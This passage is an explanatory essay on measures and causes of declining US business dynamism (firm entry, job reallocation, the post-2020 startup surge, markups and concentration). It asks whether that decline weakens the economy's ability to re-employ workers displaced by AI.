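# Does declining business dynamism weaken society's ability to absorb AI labor shocks?

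## What is business dynamism, and how could it help displaced workers?

Business dynamism is the pace at which firms start, grow, shrink and close, and jobs move between them. One common measure is the entry rate, the number of new employer firms in a year as a share of all employer firms. Peters (2024), in *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism*, puts the US rate at 13 percent in 1980 and 8 percent in 2018. Dynamism has slowed in many other rich countries too.

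The slowdown could make it harder for workers displaced by artificial intelligence to find new jobs. Displaced workers are people who lose a job because the employer closes, shrinks or abolishes the position, and they usually need a vacancy at another employer. If AI causes a rise in job loss or a fall in hiring (an "AI labor shock"), an economy with few new and growing firms might be slow to absorb the people affected. Absorption means how quickly displaced workers find new jobs and how good those jobs are. The general idea is old. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2014) note in *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* that people often credit American dynamism for the country's ability to adapt to change and recover from recessions. Applied to AI, the idea remains a hypothesis, and an obvious difficulty is that a dynamic economy also destroys many jobs.

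### Counting firms and jobs

The main annual record for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics (BDS). Its basic unit is the establishment, a single place of business, and one firm may own hundreds. *BDS Methodology* defines job creation as total employment gains at establishments that opened or grew between one March and the next, and job destruction as total losses at establishments that shrank or closed. Net growth is creation minus destruction, and job reallocation is the sum of the two.

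A firm counts as an entrant only if all its establishments are new that year, so a new branch of an old supermarket chain adds to job creation but not to entry. A firm exits only when it ceases to exist and all its establishments close, so a buyout that leaves the shops open is not an exit.

A town of 100 jobs shows how the measures fit together.

| Employer | Jobs last March | Jobs this March | Created | Destroyed |
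|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture factory | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Hospital supplier | 30 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Startups | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Town | 100 | 102 | 12 | 10 |

Net growth is 2 and reallocation is 22. To turn these into rates, the Census Bureau divides by the average of employment at the two dates, here 101, which gives a creation rate of 11.9 percent, a destruction rate of 9.9 percent and a reallocation rate of 21.8 percent. Using the average makes it possible to calculate a growth rate for startups, which have no ordinary percentage growth because they begin with zero jobs. Every startup has a growth rate of 200 percent, and every closure has a rate of minus 200 percent.

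High reallocation doesn't guarantee plentiful openings. If the factory had cut 22 jobs and nobody had hired, the town's reallocation would still have been 22. Assessing displaced workers' prospects requires looking at job creation by itself, and at which businesses create the jobs.

Decker and colleagues calculate that US establishments created an average of 16.3 million jobs a year between 1980 and 2010, about 18 percent of the workforce. New firms accounted for roughly a sixth of these jobs, new establishments of existing firms for another sixth, and expanding establishments for the remaining two-thirds. Net growth over the same period averaged only about 1.4 million jobs a year. Within five years, closures eliminate half of the jobs that a typical cohort of new firms began with, although growth among the survivors keeps the cohort's total at about 80 percent of the original. A displaced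 worker who joins a startup therefore runs a considerable risk of being displaced again.

### Jobs move, and so do workers

The movement of jobs between firms differs from the movement of workers between jobs, and much confusion comes from mixing them up. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2006), in *The Flow Approach to Labor Markets*, connect the two with an identity that holds for any employer, industry or country:

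hires − separations = job creation − job destruction

If two people quit a business and the owner replaces one of them, two workers have left and one has arrived, but only one job has been lost. In US data from around 1990 to the early 2000s, job creation and job destruction were each nearly 8 percent of employment a quarter, while hires and separations (quits, layoffs and other departures) were more than twice as large.

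This is mostly good news for displaced workers, because a vacancy can open without a new job being created, as when somebody retires or leaves for better pay. Davis and colleagues found that 16 percent of hires in a month took place at establishments that were shrinking. The Economic Innovation Group (2017), a US policy organization that campaigns for more dynamism, argues that new companies also set off chains of hiring. For example, a startup hires a cook from a café, the café hires a waiter from a hotel, and the hotel hires someone from a furniture factory. If the group is right, a new firm can help a displaced worker it never employs, and a study of only startups' own payrolls will miss part of the benefit.

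The Economic Innovation Group's *Case for Dynamism* counts how often workers quit and switch jobs as one indicator of dynamism. That makes it almost true by definition that workers move more easily in a dynamic economy. The hypothesis that dynamism helps society absorb labor shocks has content only if "dynamism" refers to firms and their jobs, and "absorption" to what then happens to people.

### Creative destruction

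The classic argument that upheaval among businesses is useful comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. His *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1950) described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction" that continually destroys its old economic structure and builds a new one. He thought price competition among similar shops mattered much less than competition from new products, technologies or forms of organization, which threatens the existence of established firms. This threat may lead even a business with no visible rival to behave as though one were about to appear.

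Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned the idea into a mathematical model of growth in 1992, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded them half of that year's economics prize for it. In their model, a firm invents a better product and patents it. The patent lets the firm charge more than its costs and earn monopoly profits, so other firms spend on research in the hope of doing the same. Eventually one of them invents something better still, and its product drives the old leader from the market. The economy grows as this sequence repeats, with each product building on the knowledge in the one before.

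What keeps the process from speeding up without limit is that research by rivals makes leadership less valuable. In a simple form, the value of being the leader is

*V* = *π* / (*r* + *p*)

where *π* is the yearly profit, *r* the interest rate and *p* the yearly rate at which a rival's invention ends the leader's run. With a profit of 10, an interest rate of 5 percent and a replacement rate of 5 percent, leadership is worth 100. Raise the replacement rate to 15 percent and it is worth 50, so firms have less reason to pay for research. The amount of research settles where these pressures balance.

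The balance may not be the best one for society. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains that firms may do too little research, because later inventors build on an idea without paying its originator, or too much, because a trivial improvement can win a firm all of a rival's profit. So the theory gives no general reason to think that more churn is better. Nor is more competition always better. Olovsson and Popov's *Understanding sustained growth* (2025) points out that innovation suffers both when rivals copy everything immediately and when a monopolist faces no threat from competitors.

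Fast growth eliminates more jobs and may cause high unemployment. The Nobel Prize account recommends protecting workers while letting their jobs go, through income support and help in moving to more productive workplaces. Schumpeter opposed propping up old industries forever, but he saw sense in slowing a collapse that would cause avoidable unemployment, to turn a rout into an "orderly retreat". His argument therefore doesn't support dynamism at any speed. Large, secure incumbents (firms already established in a market) might shed workers gradually where many weaker ones would fail at the same time.

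### Displacement and reinstatement

Creative destruction is about firms and products. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) breaks jobs into tasks to show how automation affects work. Automation has a displacement effect because machines take over tasks that people used to do. A reinstatement effect counteracts this when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

An accounts office might have ten tasks of equal value, eight of them done by people. If software takes over two of those eight, labor's share of the office's output falls from 80 percent to 60. Total wages may still recover if lower costs bring in enough new customers, but sales would have to rise by a third. If the software then starts rejecting odd-looking invoices, the office needs people to investigate them. With this new task, people do seven of eleven tasks and labor's share rises to 64 percent,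 so reinstatement makes up for only part of the loss.

(The displacement effect concerns tasks, and a displaced worker is a person who has lost a job. An office can automate two tasks and dismiss nobody.)

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that US employment grew more slowly over the three decades before their paper because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth weakened. Business dynamism declined during an overlapping period, but their estimates can't establish that a shortage of startups slowed the creation of new tasks. The estimates use industry-level data, which don't distinguish tasks introduced by new firms from those introduced by old ones, and large established firms such as banks can also create new occupations.

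### The hypothesis as a chain

Put together, these ideas give an argument in four links:

1. Fewer firms enter, and incumbents become stronger.
2. Fewer vacancies open outside the firms that are shrinking.
3. Displaced workers take longer to find work, or settle for worse work.
4. An AI labor shock of any given size does more damage.

The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics research center at the University of Chicago, treats slower job reallocation as implying fewer job opportunities, longer spells of unemployment and lower wage growth, which is close to the middle of this chain. That inference depends on several further assumptions.

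Incumbents may do the hiring that startups would have done. Peters argues that less entry weakens competition and lets incumbents raise their markups, the gap between price and cost. A firm that charges more generally sells less and needs fewer workers. But Peters also reports that the average US firm grew from 20 employees in 1980 to 24 in 2018. If larger incumbents fully replace the missing startups, the number of vacancies need not fall.

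A sluggish economy also displaces fewer people. A town that creates and destroys 5 jobs a year has as many new jobs per lost job as one that creates and destroys 12. The first town's weakness would appear only if an outside shock, such as AI, raised job destruction to 12 while creation stayed at 5. Its ability to absorb the shock therefore depends mainly on how strongly employers respond to changed conditions, and the ordinary level of churn is an imperfect guide to that. Some evidence suggests that this response has weakened. Research by Decker and colleagues, summarized in Brookings' *Declining business dynamism*, found that the more productive firms in an industry no longer add workers, relative to their less productive rivals, as reliably as they once did. That study concerned productivity and did not follow laid-off workers.

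AI could also break the link between vacancies and human hiring. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems apply for openings alongside people. In the simulation, when AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, firms expand from 250 positions to 312, but unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points because AI fills about a third of the positions. New firms might even cause displacement. In the theoretical model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI displaces people gradually where firms mix humans and machines, but can do so suddenly where firms staffed only by machines undercut firms staffed only by humans. The entry of such machine-only firms would raise measured dynamism, if they had any employees, and make it harder for the economy to absorb displaced workers. Both models' results depend on their assumptions about AI's cost and abilities.

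The last step in the argument, that slower re-employment does more damage, is the most certain. If each displaced worker spends twice as long without pay, lost earnings double, and unemployment rises for any given rate of job loss. The damage may also spread, because displaced workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each keep the full saving from automating while most of the lost consumer spending falls on their rivals. Competition creates this incentive to automate in the model, which is another reason to doubt that a more crowded market always protects workers.

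An AI labor shock may not involve layoffs. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found that by late 2025, employment at Danish firms that began using AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent behind its earlier path, relative to firms that had not, because the adopters hired less. Such a shock falls on school-leavers and the already unemployed, who find fewer job openings. Business dynamism might matter as much to them as to displaced workers, though official layoff counts would not include them.

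### Other routes to a new job

Displaced workers can find jobs at existing firms as well as new ones. Growing incumbents are the largest source of new jobs, based on figures for 1980 to 2010, and firms also hire to replace workers who leave.

Workers may also change tasks without changing employers. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, report that since the arrival of large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), US workers in occupations highly exposed to AI have had larger falls in job-finding and job-switching than other workers. Over the same period, they have changed activities within their existing jobs noticeably more often. If firms retrain people on that scale, some of the adjustment happens inside firms, and weak entry of new firms matters less. But this retraining does not help workers whose firm has closed.

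Governments also hire, and their budgets depend little on how many companies opened last year. Other workers become self-employed, like a laid-off translator who takes freelance work, possibly for a poorer living. The Census Bureau's series covers only private firms with at least one employee, so the translator's business isn't counted until it hires someone.

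## How far has dynamism fallen, and did the surge after 2020 reverse it?

The US entry rate fell from 13 percent in 1980 to 8 percent in 2018. The share of workers employed by young firms, those up to about five years old, also fell, from about 20 percent in the 1980s to about 10 percent by the 2010s. This share keeps falling for several years after the entry rate stops falling, because the larger cohorts of earlier years take time to age out of the young category.

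Both measures come from the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics. The edition announced in *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) covers 1978 to March 2023, so it includes only the first part of the surge in new businesses that began in 2020. More recent evidence has to come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which tracks jobs every quarter using employers' unemployment insurance reports.

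### Job reallocation, hires and quits

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) counted 7.4 million private-sector jobs created and 7.3 million destroyed in the first quarter of 2026, each equal to 5.5 percent of employment. Davis and colleagues reported that creation and destruction were each nearly 8 percent a quarter between about 1990 and the early 2000s. The quarterly job reallocation rate, the sum of the two, has therefore fallen from more than 15 percent to 11 percent, a drop of nearly 30 percent.

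Existing businesses create most new jobs. Expanding establishments added 5.9 million of the 7.4 million jobs created, and opening establishments added 1.5 million. Openings include seasonal businesses that reopen each year, such as beach cafés and ski lodges. New establishments added only 949,000 jobs, or 13 percent of the total.

Figures for workers, as opposed to jobs, come from the monthly Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin 2026) reports its results for October 2026: employers hired workers equal to 3.4 percent of employment, 2.1 percent of workers quit, and employers laid off or discharged 1 percent, a rate near historic lows. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the hires rate was close to 4 percent and the quits rate was about 2.3 percent. Quits peaked at about 3 percent during the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, but by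 October 2026 both hires and quits were below their 2019 rates. The openings rate rose to 4.6 percent that month, the highest since May 2024, while the hires rate did not change.

Workers in a less dynamic economy are unusually unlikely to lose their jobs, but those who do face slower hiring and fewer vacancies left by people who quit. Because job destruction has slowed about as much as job creation, the decline has not by itself left more people out of work, which is consistent with the low layoff rate. These figures come from calm conditions, so we can't tell from them whether employers would hire faster if AI pushed job destruction back up to 8 percent a quarter.

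### Other rich countries

Entry and job reallocation have also slowed since about 2000 in most of the rich countries that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has studied, though by differing amounts. Levels are harder to compare across countries than trends. Eurostat's *3.5 million new businesses opened in 2024 in the EU* (2026) includes businesses with no employees, while the US entry rate excludes them, so comparing the two directly would inflate European entry relative to American entry. Eurostat is the EU's statistical office.

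### What happened after 2020

In mid-2020, with much of the economy shut, Americans began applying to start businesses in unusual numbers. Decker (2025), drawing mostly on joint work with John Haltiwanger, reports in *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?* that applications with characteristics typical of future employers rose 35 percent. New establishments followed, and births of new firms jumped in the year to March 2022.

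Jobs followed too. From the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2024, new establishments added about 1 million jobs a quarter, against 850,000 in 2019. New firms added 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024, the most since 2007. Set beside each other, these figures suggest that about half of the jobs at new establishments were at new firms and the other half at new branches of old ones. (The match is rough, because a firm that opens and closes within a year can appear in the quarterly figures and be missing from the annual ones.)

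The gain is real but fairly small. The surge added about 150,000 jobs a quarter, or 600,000 a year, which is about 2 percent of the roughly 30.6 million jobs US private employers created in 2025, based on the sum of quarterly totals. The recent figure of 1.9 million jobs a year is also still below the earlier norm. Decker and colleagues calculated in 2014 that new firms created an average of roughly 2.7 million jobs a year between 1980 and 2010, when the workforce was smaller. The older figures use Census data and the recent ones use BLS data, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain, but there clearly was one.

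Closures have since caught up with openings. The table shows annual totals of the quarterly BLS figures. A "death" is an establishment that has had no employees for four quarters in a row, so the figures for 2025 are incomplete.

| Year | New establishments (thousands) | Jobs at them (thousands) | Jobs per new establishment | Deaths (thousands) | Jobs lost in deaths (thousands) | Births minus deaths, in jobs (thousands) |
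|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,038 | 3,410 | 3.3 | 925 | 3,047 | 363 |
| 2021 | 1,398 | 3,955 | 2.8 | 935 | 2,781 | 1,174 |
| 2022 | 1,407 | 4,092 | 2.9 | 1,160 | 3,482 | 610 |
| 2023 | 1,307 | 3,954 | 3.0 | 1,202 | 3,546 | 408 |
| 2024 | 1,291 | 3,887 | 3.0 | 1,225 | 3,600 | 287 |
| 2025 | 1,305 | 3,946 | 3.0 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

In 2021 new establishments added 1.2 million more jobs than were lost at establishments that shut down. By 2024 the difference was under 300,000, less than in 2019. A drop is roughly what one would expect after many businesses open at once, since young businesses often fail. A displaced worker could still find a job at a new establishment more easily in 2024 than in 2019, because new establishments were adding more jobs, but more people were also losing jobs at establishments that shut down.

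The surge has mostly faded when measured as a rate. New establishments made up a little over 3 percent of all establishments per quarter in 2019, 4.3 percent at the end of 2021, and 3.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so about three-quarters of the rise has gone. Jobs at new establishments made up 0.6 or 0.7 percent of employment per quarter in 2019, 0.9 percent at the peak, and 0.7 percent in early 2026.

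Recent job growth has favored large employers. Over the four quarters to March 2026, firms with fewer than 50 employees lost a net total of about 125,000 jobs, while firms with 250 or more gained about 198,000. These figures don't measure startups, since small firms are often old, but they give no sign that new businesses are replacing incumbents as the main source of growth.

### Where the new businesses came from

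Decker finds that the surge was partly an adjustment to new ways of living and working. Business applications moved outward from dense city centers as more people worked from home. Online sellers drove a burst of applications in retail, and applications in transport and warehousing peaked during the supply-chain crises of 2021. Applications in high-tech industries climbed steadily and were still edging up in 2025, and Decker lists AI among the likely reasons. In the leading tech sectors, though, new branches of existing firms increased more than establishments belonging to new firms.

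Government stimulus probably contributed to the surge. Decker and Haltiwanger measured how strongly firm entry in each industry had moved with government spending and tax changes before the pandemic. Industries where the link had been stronger also had larger surges in 2021 and 2022. The pattern was similar for industries where entry had followed interest rates on ten-year government bonds or house prices. The burden of federal regulation showed no relationship to the surge once they gave more weight to industries with more firms.

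Those results concern the number of firms. When the two economists tested all the explanations together, again weighting by the number of firms, sensitivity to stimulus still helped predict which industries gained firms, but not which gained jobs at new firms. The work is preliminary and compares industries, so it can't show what would have happened without the stimulus. If easy money brought in many of the new firms, tighter money could be one reason the surge cooled. Decker suggests tighter money as a reason why applications have recently held up better than the arrival of new employers.

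Most other countries had no comparable surge, though Decker counts Australia and France among the exceptions. The pandemic also struck countries that had no boom, which is evidence that it didn't produce the American boom alone. Decker considers the cause an open question.

### Why an application is not an employer

News reports about a startup boom often cite the largest number available, monthly business applications. These are requests for a federal tax identification number, which people make for many reasons, such as opening a bank account for a freelance business. Many applicants never hire anybody.

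The Census Bureau recorded 534,947 business applications in September 2026 and projected that 29,022 of them, or 5.4 percent, would lead to a business with a payroll within four quarters (*Business Formation Statistics*, 2026). Nordqvist (2026) reports in *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* that applications fell 6 percent to 501,609 in October, while projected employers fell only 1.8 percent to 27,867. Total applications can rise or fall a good deal with little effect on the number of businesses likely to hire.

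The Census Bureau therefore publishes narrower categories alongside the total:

- High-propensity applications have characteristics that have made applicants likely to become employers in the past.
- Corporation applications come from corporations.
- Planned-wage applications give a date on which the business expects to start paying wages.

A planned-wage application is the closest of these to a statement of intent to hire. The number has drifted down over the years in which the total rose. Much of the growth in applications has therefore come from people who, when they applied, had no date in mind for employing anyone. For a displaced worker looking for a vacancy, the falling series is the more informative of the two. (Some laid-off people will file an application themselves, and for them the total matters more.)

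Even the projections of future employers are uncertain. The Census Bureau (2026) noted in its June 2026 release that its records of actual formations ended with the fourth quarter of 2023, so the figures for later applicants are estimates of how many will go on to hire. These estimates will be too high if later applicants hire less readily than earlier ones with the same characteristics, perhaps because software does work that an employee would once have done. The latest projections have been declining anyway, from 29,741 for June applicants to 27,867 for October applicants.

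A version of this problem has already appeared in retail. Decker compared the number of new firms predicted from business applications with the number that formed. The predictions were good in most sectors, but retail produced far fewer employers than expected. Decker suggests that some applicants were not serious about starting a business and that others became online sellers without employees.

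Starting with the January 2026 release, the Census Bureau (2026) removed applications connected with internet sales from the high-propensity and corporation categories and revised both series all the way back. Older statements about high-propensity applications, including Decker's June 2025 figure of a 35 percent rise, therefore no longer match the current series.

### Smaller newcomers

New establishments have also become smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in a 2023 article that they created an average of 6.4 jobs each in one quarter of 1996 and 2.7 at the lowest point, in 2021. The average has since recovered slightly, to about 3.

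Newcomers that survive don't make up the difference by growing faster. Establishments that opened in 1994 started with an average of 7.2 employees in the agency's annual data, and the ones still open after five years employed 13.2. For those that opened in 2017 the averages were 4.2 and 8.2. The later group was about 60 percent as large at each stage. (The annual figures run higher than the quarterly birth weights because the agency measures them differently, from one March to the next.)

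New establishments created about 5.2 million jobs in 1998, or about 4.9 percent of the roughly 105 million private-sector jobs at the time. In 2025 they created 3.9 million, or 3 percent of about 133 million. The share was about 2.7 percent in 2019, so the surge after 2020 has reversed only around a tenth of the decline between 1998 and 2019.

### Two agencies, two counts

The BLS and the Census Bureau disagree about how many businesses there are. Each keeps a register of establishments, and the BLS register has grown much faster since the 1990s. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *New U.S. Business Establishments*, put the gap at roughly 1.6 million establishments by 2023, which is large compared with the 9.5 million private establishments in the BLS job figures for early 2026. Someone who relied on the BLS data alone might conclude that business formation had been healthy for decades,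 because the number of new establishments in that data generally rose from the early 1990s. Over the same period, the entry rate in the Census data was falling.

Part of this contradiction arises because the BLS figure is a count of establishments, which tends to rise as the economy grows, while the Census entry rate is a share of firms. But the gap of 1.6 million is between two measures of the same thing. Cao and colleagues linked the two agencies' confidential records, business by business, and identified two main causes of the gap.

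The BLS register includes a large and growing number of employers serving elderly and disabled people that the Census Bureau's register excludes. The two registers also divide up firms with several sites differently, and many firms have substantially more establishments in the BLS register than in the Census one. Suppose a dental chain has 60 employees at three clinics. A register that lists the chain as three establishments instead of one shows two more establishments and an average size of 20 employees instead of 60, but the same number of firms and jobs.

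Both causes matter most for the decline in the size of new establishments. Splitting firms into more sites lowers the average size, and so does adding care employers, if they tend to be small. Cao and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies substantially affect the measured size distribution of establishments. Part of the fall in the average size of new establishments, from 6.4 employees to about 3, may therefore reflect what the BLS counts as an establishment, and a claim such as "startups are half the size they used to be" needs that caveat.

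The evidence for a fall in the entry rate is stronger. The rate comes from the Census register and counts firms, so a dispute over how many sites each firm has makes little difference to it. It misses the growth of care employers, so it describes the rest of the economy better than home care, where some displaced workers might look for jobs.

Job reallocation has fallen in the BLS figures. Listing more of firms' sites as separate establishments would tend to raise that measure. If the dental chain moves five people from one clinic to another, a register that lists its three clinics separately shows five jobs destroyed and five created, while a register that lists them as one establishment shows no change. A growing tendency to list sites separately would therefore have hidden some of the decline.

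The gap between the BLS and Census Bureau registers built up gradually over three decades, so it is a poor explanation for the surge after 2020. The quarterly number of new establishments jumped by just under a third between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021, with no comparable jump in deaths until 2022. The gap could explain some of the smaller difference that remains between 2019 and 2025, since the BLS register may have kept adding care employers that the Census Bureau would leave out.

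The total number of jobs at new establishments depends less than their average size on how registers divide businesses into establishments. Ten jobs add the same amount to the total whether a register lists them at one new site or two. The wider BLS coverage should, if anything, have raised the total, but it still fell by about a quarter between 1998 and 2025.

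## Why did dynamism decline?

Economists have four main explanations for the decline, and the cause matters to displaced workers as much as the size. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies. If fewer young people come of age there, both numbers might drop to 80, leaving one vacancy per job seeker. If incumbents keep new firms out, vacancies might drop to 80 while 100 people are still looking. The firm entry rate could fall equally in both cases. None of the studies below measures vacancies per job seeker, so we have to infer what each explanation implies for displaced workers from how its model works.

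### Fewer new workers

US labor force growth slowed from about 2.5 percent a year around 1980 to about 1.1 percent just before the recession that began in late 2007. By then, the baby boomers had all reached adulthood and women's participation in paid work had stopped rising. In *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2019) argue that an economy with fewer new workers needs fewer new firms.

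Take an economy with 100 firms of 20 workers each, where 9 firms close every year. If the workforce grows by 2.5 percent, 50 more people need jobs. Existing firms could take them, but each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before, so they would do it only at lower wages. Lower wages make it more profitable to start a firm, and new firms open until wages recover. The economy therefore needs 2.5 extra firms plus 9 replacements, which makes 11.5 new firms among 102.5, an entry rate of 11.2 percent. If the workforce grows by only 1 percent, 10 new firms among 101 are enough, and the entry rate is 9.9 percent. The general formula is

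startup rate = (*η* + *x*) / (1 + *η*)

where *η* is the growth rate of the labor supply and *x* the share of firms that close each year. There is also a feedback. Young firms fail more often than old ones, so an economy with fewer young firms has fewer closures and needs fewer replacements. In the full model, one point less labor supply growth eventually lowers the startup rate by about 1.3 points, of which 0.4 comes from this feedback.

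Karahan and colleagues tested the idea by comparing US states. A booming state attracts both workers and new firms, so a simple correlation is weak evidence that one causes the other. To isolate the effect of labor supply, they used birth rates from twenty years earlier, which today's business conditions can't have caused, and long-standing patterns of migration between states. A one-percentage-point increase in labor supply growth raised a state's startup rate by about 1.2 points, close to what the model predicts.

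They also checked whether higher costs of starting a business, for instance because of regulation, could have done the same thing. Those costs would have had to more than double. In the model that pushes wages down, so new firms open with 3.3 more employees on average and young firms fail much less often. Neither happened. The average new firm in the Census data had about 6 employees throughout 1979 to 2007, and the failure rate of young firms barely moved. (The shrinking newcomers of the previous section are establishments in the BLS register, up to a later date.)

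The estimated share of the fall that this explains has shrunk with each revision. Karahan and colleagues put it at roughly two-thirds in one draft and 60 percent in a later one. The published article, *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2024), puts the share at roughly half. The estimate also depends on the measure. In the 60 percent draft, growth in the working-age population explained only about a third of the fall between 1979 and 2007, because it leaves out the change in women's participation.

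In *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics*, Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania (2022) attribute far more of the decline to the same cause. In their model, a fall of about 2 percentage points in labor force growth produces the whole 6-point fall in the entry rate between 1978 and 2014. About 1.9 points come directly from slower labor force growth, and 1.8 come from a lower closure rate as the population of firms aged. Another 2.1 come from average firm size, which was shrinking in 1978, when many new firms were entering, but growing by 2014. A small residual makes up the rest.

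More than half of the fall is a delayed effect of the baby boom. Unusually many firms were founded in the late 1970s, and by 2014 the survivors were old. If that is right, the decline is usually measured from near a peak, and some of it is a return to normal. Hopenhayn and colleagues expect the entry rate to recover by about a point by 2060, even though labor force growth should slow further. I would be wary of using the full 6-point fall, though, because the 2007–09 recession also hurt startups. Karahan and colleagues end their analysis in 2007 to avoid it.

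In this account, slower labor force growth doesn't lower wages or change how incumbents behave, so a displaced worker need not be worse off. This logic offers some comfort about AI, because displaced workers add to the labor available to other employers, much as the baby boomers did, and new firms should form to hire them. But that adjustment happens over the long run and depends on entrepreneurs being free to enter. Karahan and colleagues note that incumbents' market power would weaken it, and with a typical estimate of how entry costs rise as more firms enter, the response is about a quarter smaller. Unlike workers displaced by AI, the baby boomers also didn't enter the labor force alongside a technology that could do some of their work.

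### Knowledge that stays with the leaders

Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States*, attribute the decline to a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to their rivals. In their basic model, each market has two firms, a leader and a follower that represents all the other firms. When the two are equally productive, price competition eliminates profit. When one is more productive, it takes the whole market and charges a markup equal to its productivity advantage.

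A tie ends when either firm makes an innovation, which each does at a rate *a*. A lead ends when the follower innovates, at rate *b*, or when knowledge reaches it anyway, at rate *d*, for example because a patent expires. Once the two flows balance, the share of markets with a dominant firm is

*μ* = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *d*)

With *a* at 10 percent a year, *b* at 5 percent and *d* at 10 percent, 57 percent of markets have a dominant firm. If *d* falls to 3 percent, that share rises to 71 percent. If leaders are 20 percent more productive than followers, the fall in *d* raises the average markup from 11.4 to 14.3 percent and lowers labor's share of output from 90.5 to 88.1 percent.

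Firms' reactions add to this. A lead that lasts longer is worth more, so tied firms compete harder to get ahead at first, and more markets end up with a dominant firm. In the fuller model, followers who have fallen far behind then give up, strong incumbents deter potential entrants, and leaders who face little threat do less research. Akcigit and Ates think this sequence could help explain why US productivity growth sped up from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and then slowed.

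To compare causes, they set the fuller model to match the economy before 1980 and changed one thing at a time: corporate taxes, research subsidies, entry costs, the spread of knowledge, interest rates, the difficulty of finding new ideas and workers' bargaining power. Only a slower spread of knowledge moved all nine trends they tracked in the right direction, including concentration, entry and job reallocation. Weaker bargaining power, for example, raised markups, matching the trend, but also raised entry, which had actually fallen. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the slower spread of knowledge accounts for at least half of each trend and more than 70 percent of most.

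Nobody observes the rate *d* directly, which is the weak point of this explanation, so Akcigit and Ates look for indirect evidence in patents. The 1 percent of innovating firms with the largest patent stocks registered about 35 percent of new patents in the early 1980s and almost 50 percent three decades later. Their share of patents bought from others rose from 30 to 55 percent. Inventors who move to large incumbents earn more but innovate less than those who move to young firms. This evidence is consistent with leaders using patents to block rivals, but also with research becoming more expensive and favoring large firms.

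This explanation is worse news for displaced workers than the demographic one, because potential employers stay out of the market even when people are available to hire. But the basic model has no unemployment, so the harm to workers appears as a smaller share of output going to labor. The model supports the idea that entrenched leaders hurt workers, but it does not show that they make job searches longer.

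### Superstar firms and rising markups

Market concentration, the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms, has risen nationally. Akcigit and Ates cite David Autor and coauthors, who found that the top 4 and top 20 firms in an industry take a larger share of sales than in the early 1980s, and that labor's share of income fell most in the most concentrated industries. Autor's group attributes this to "superstar" firms, very productive companies that win most of their industry's customers.

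Retail shows that such a change can both lower dynamism and raise productivity. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop retailers' share of sales and employment fell from a half to a third as national chains expanded. The chains' stores are about 35 percent more productive than single-shop retailers, and they open and close at about one-fifteenth the rate. A cashier at a chain is less likely to lose a job because the store fails, but fewer new stores open to hire cashiers who do lose their jobs.

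Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger give a less benign account, in which markups have risen sharply since the 1980s, above all at the largest firms. Market power would directly affect hiring because, when a firm with strong market power becomes more productive, it tends to change its price more and its output less than a firm in a competitive market would, so it hires fewer workers.

Both trends depend on how one measures them. Hopenhayn and colleagues cite work by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter, in which concentration rose nationally but fell locally. If a national coffee chain opens in a town with two cafés, the chain's national share goes up while the town's residents have three places to choose from instead of two. Hopenhayn and colleagues also looked at employment. The share of workers at firms with 250 or more employees rose from 51.6 to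 57.3 percent between 1978 and 2014, but old firms are larger, and without the aging of firms the share would, if anything, have fallen. (Concentration among the employers in a worker's own area is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

The dispute over markups is about measurement. Economists rarely see a firm's true costs, so De Loecker and coauthors estimate the markup by dividing the percentage rise in output from 1 percent more of an input by that input's share of revenue. If 1 percent more flour and labor gives a bakery 0.9 percent more bread, and flour and labor cost 75 percent of revenue, the markup is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, or 20 percent above cost. If the bakery then spends more on advertising and cuts flour and labor to 70 percent of revenue, the measured markup rises to 29 percent, even if the bakery earns no more than before. Critics such as James Traina argue that leaving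 out selling and administrative expenses inflated the measured rise in this way.

Costly hiring also makes markups look higher than they are. If recruiting and training are expensive, a growing bakery will run short-staffed and spend a smaller share of its revenue on wages, so the formula will give a higher markup. Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024), in *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, estimate that rising costs of this kind could account for about half of the measured increase in markups.

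### Firms that respond less

Job reallocation could have slowed because businesses face smaller shocks or because they respond less to them. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) find that shocks have grown larger while responses have weakened, and that the weaker responses explain a significant fraction of the fall in reallocation.

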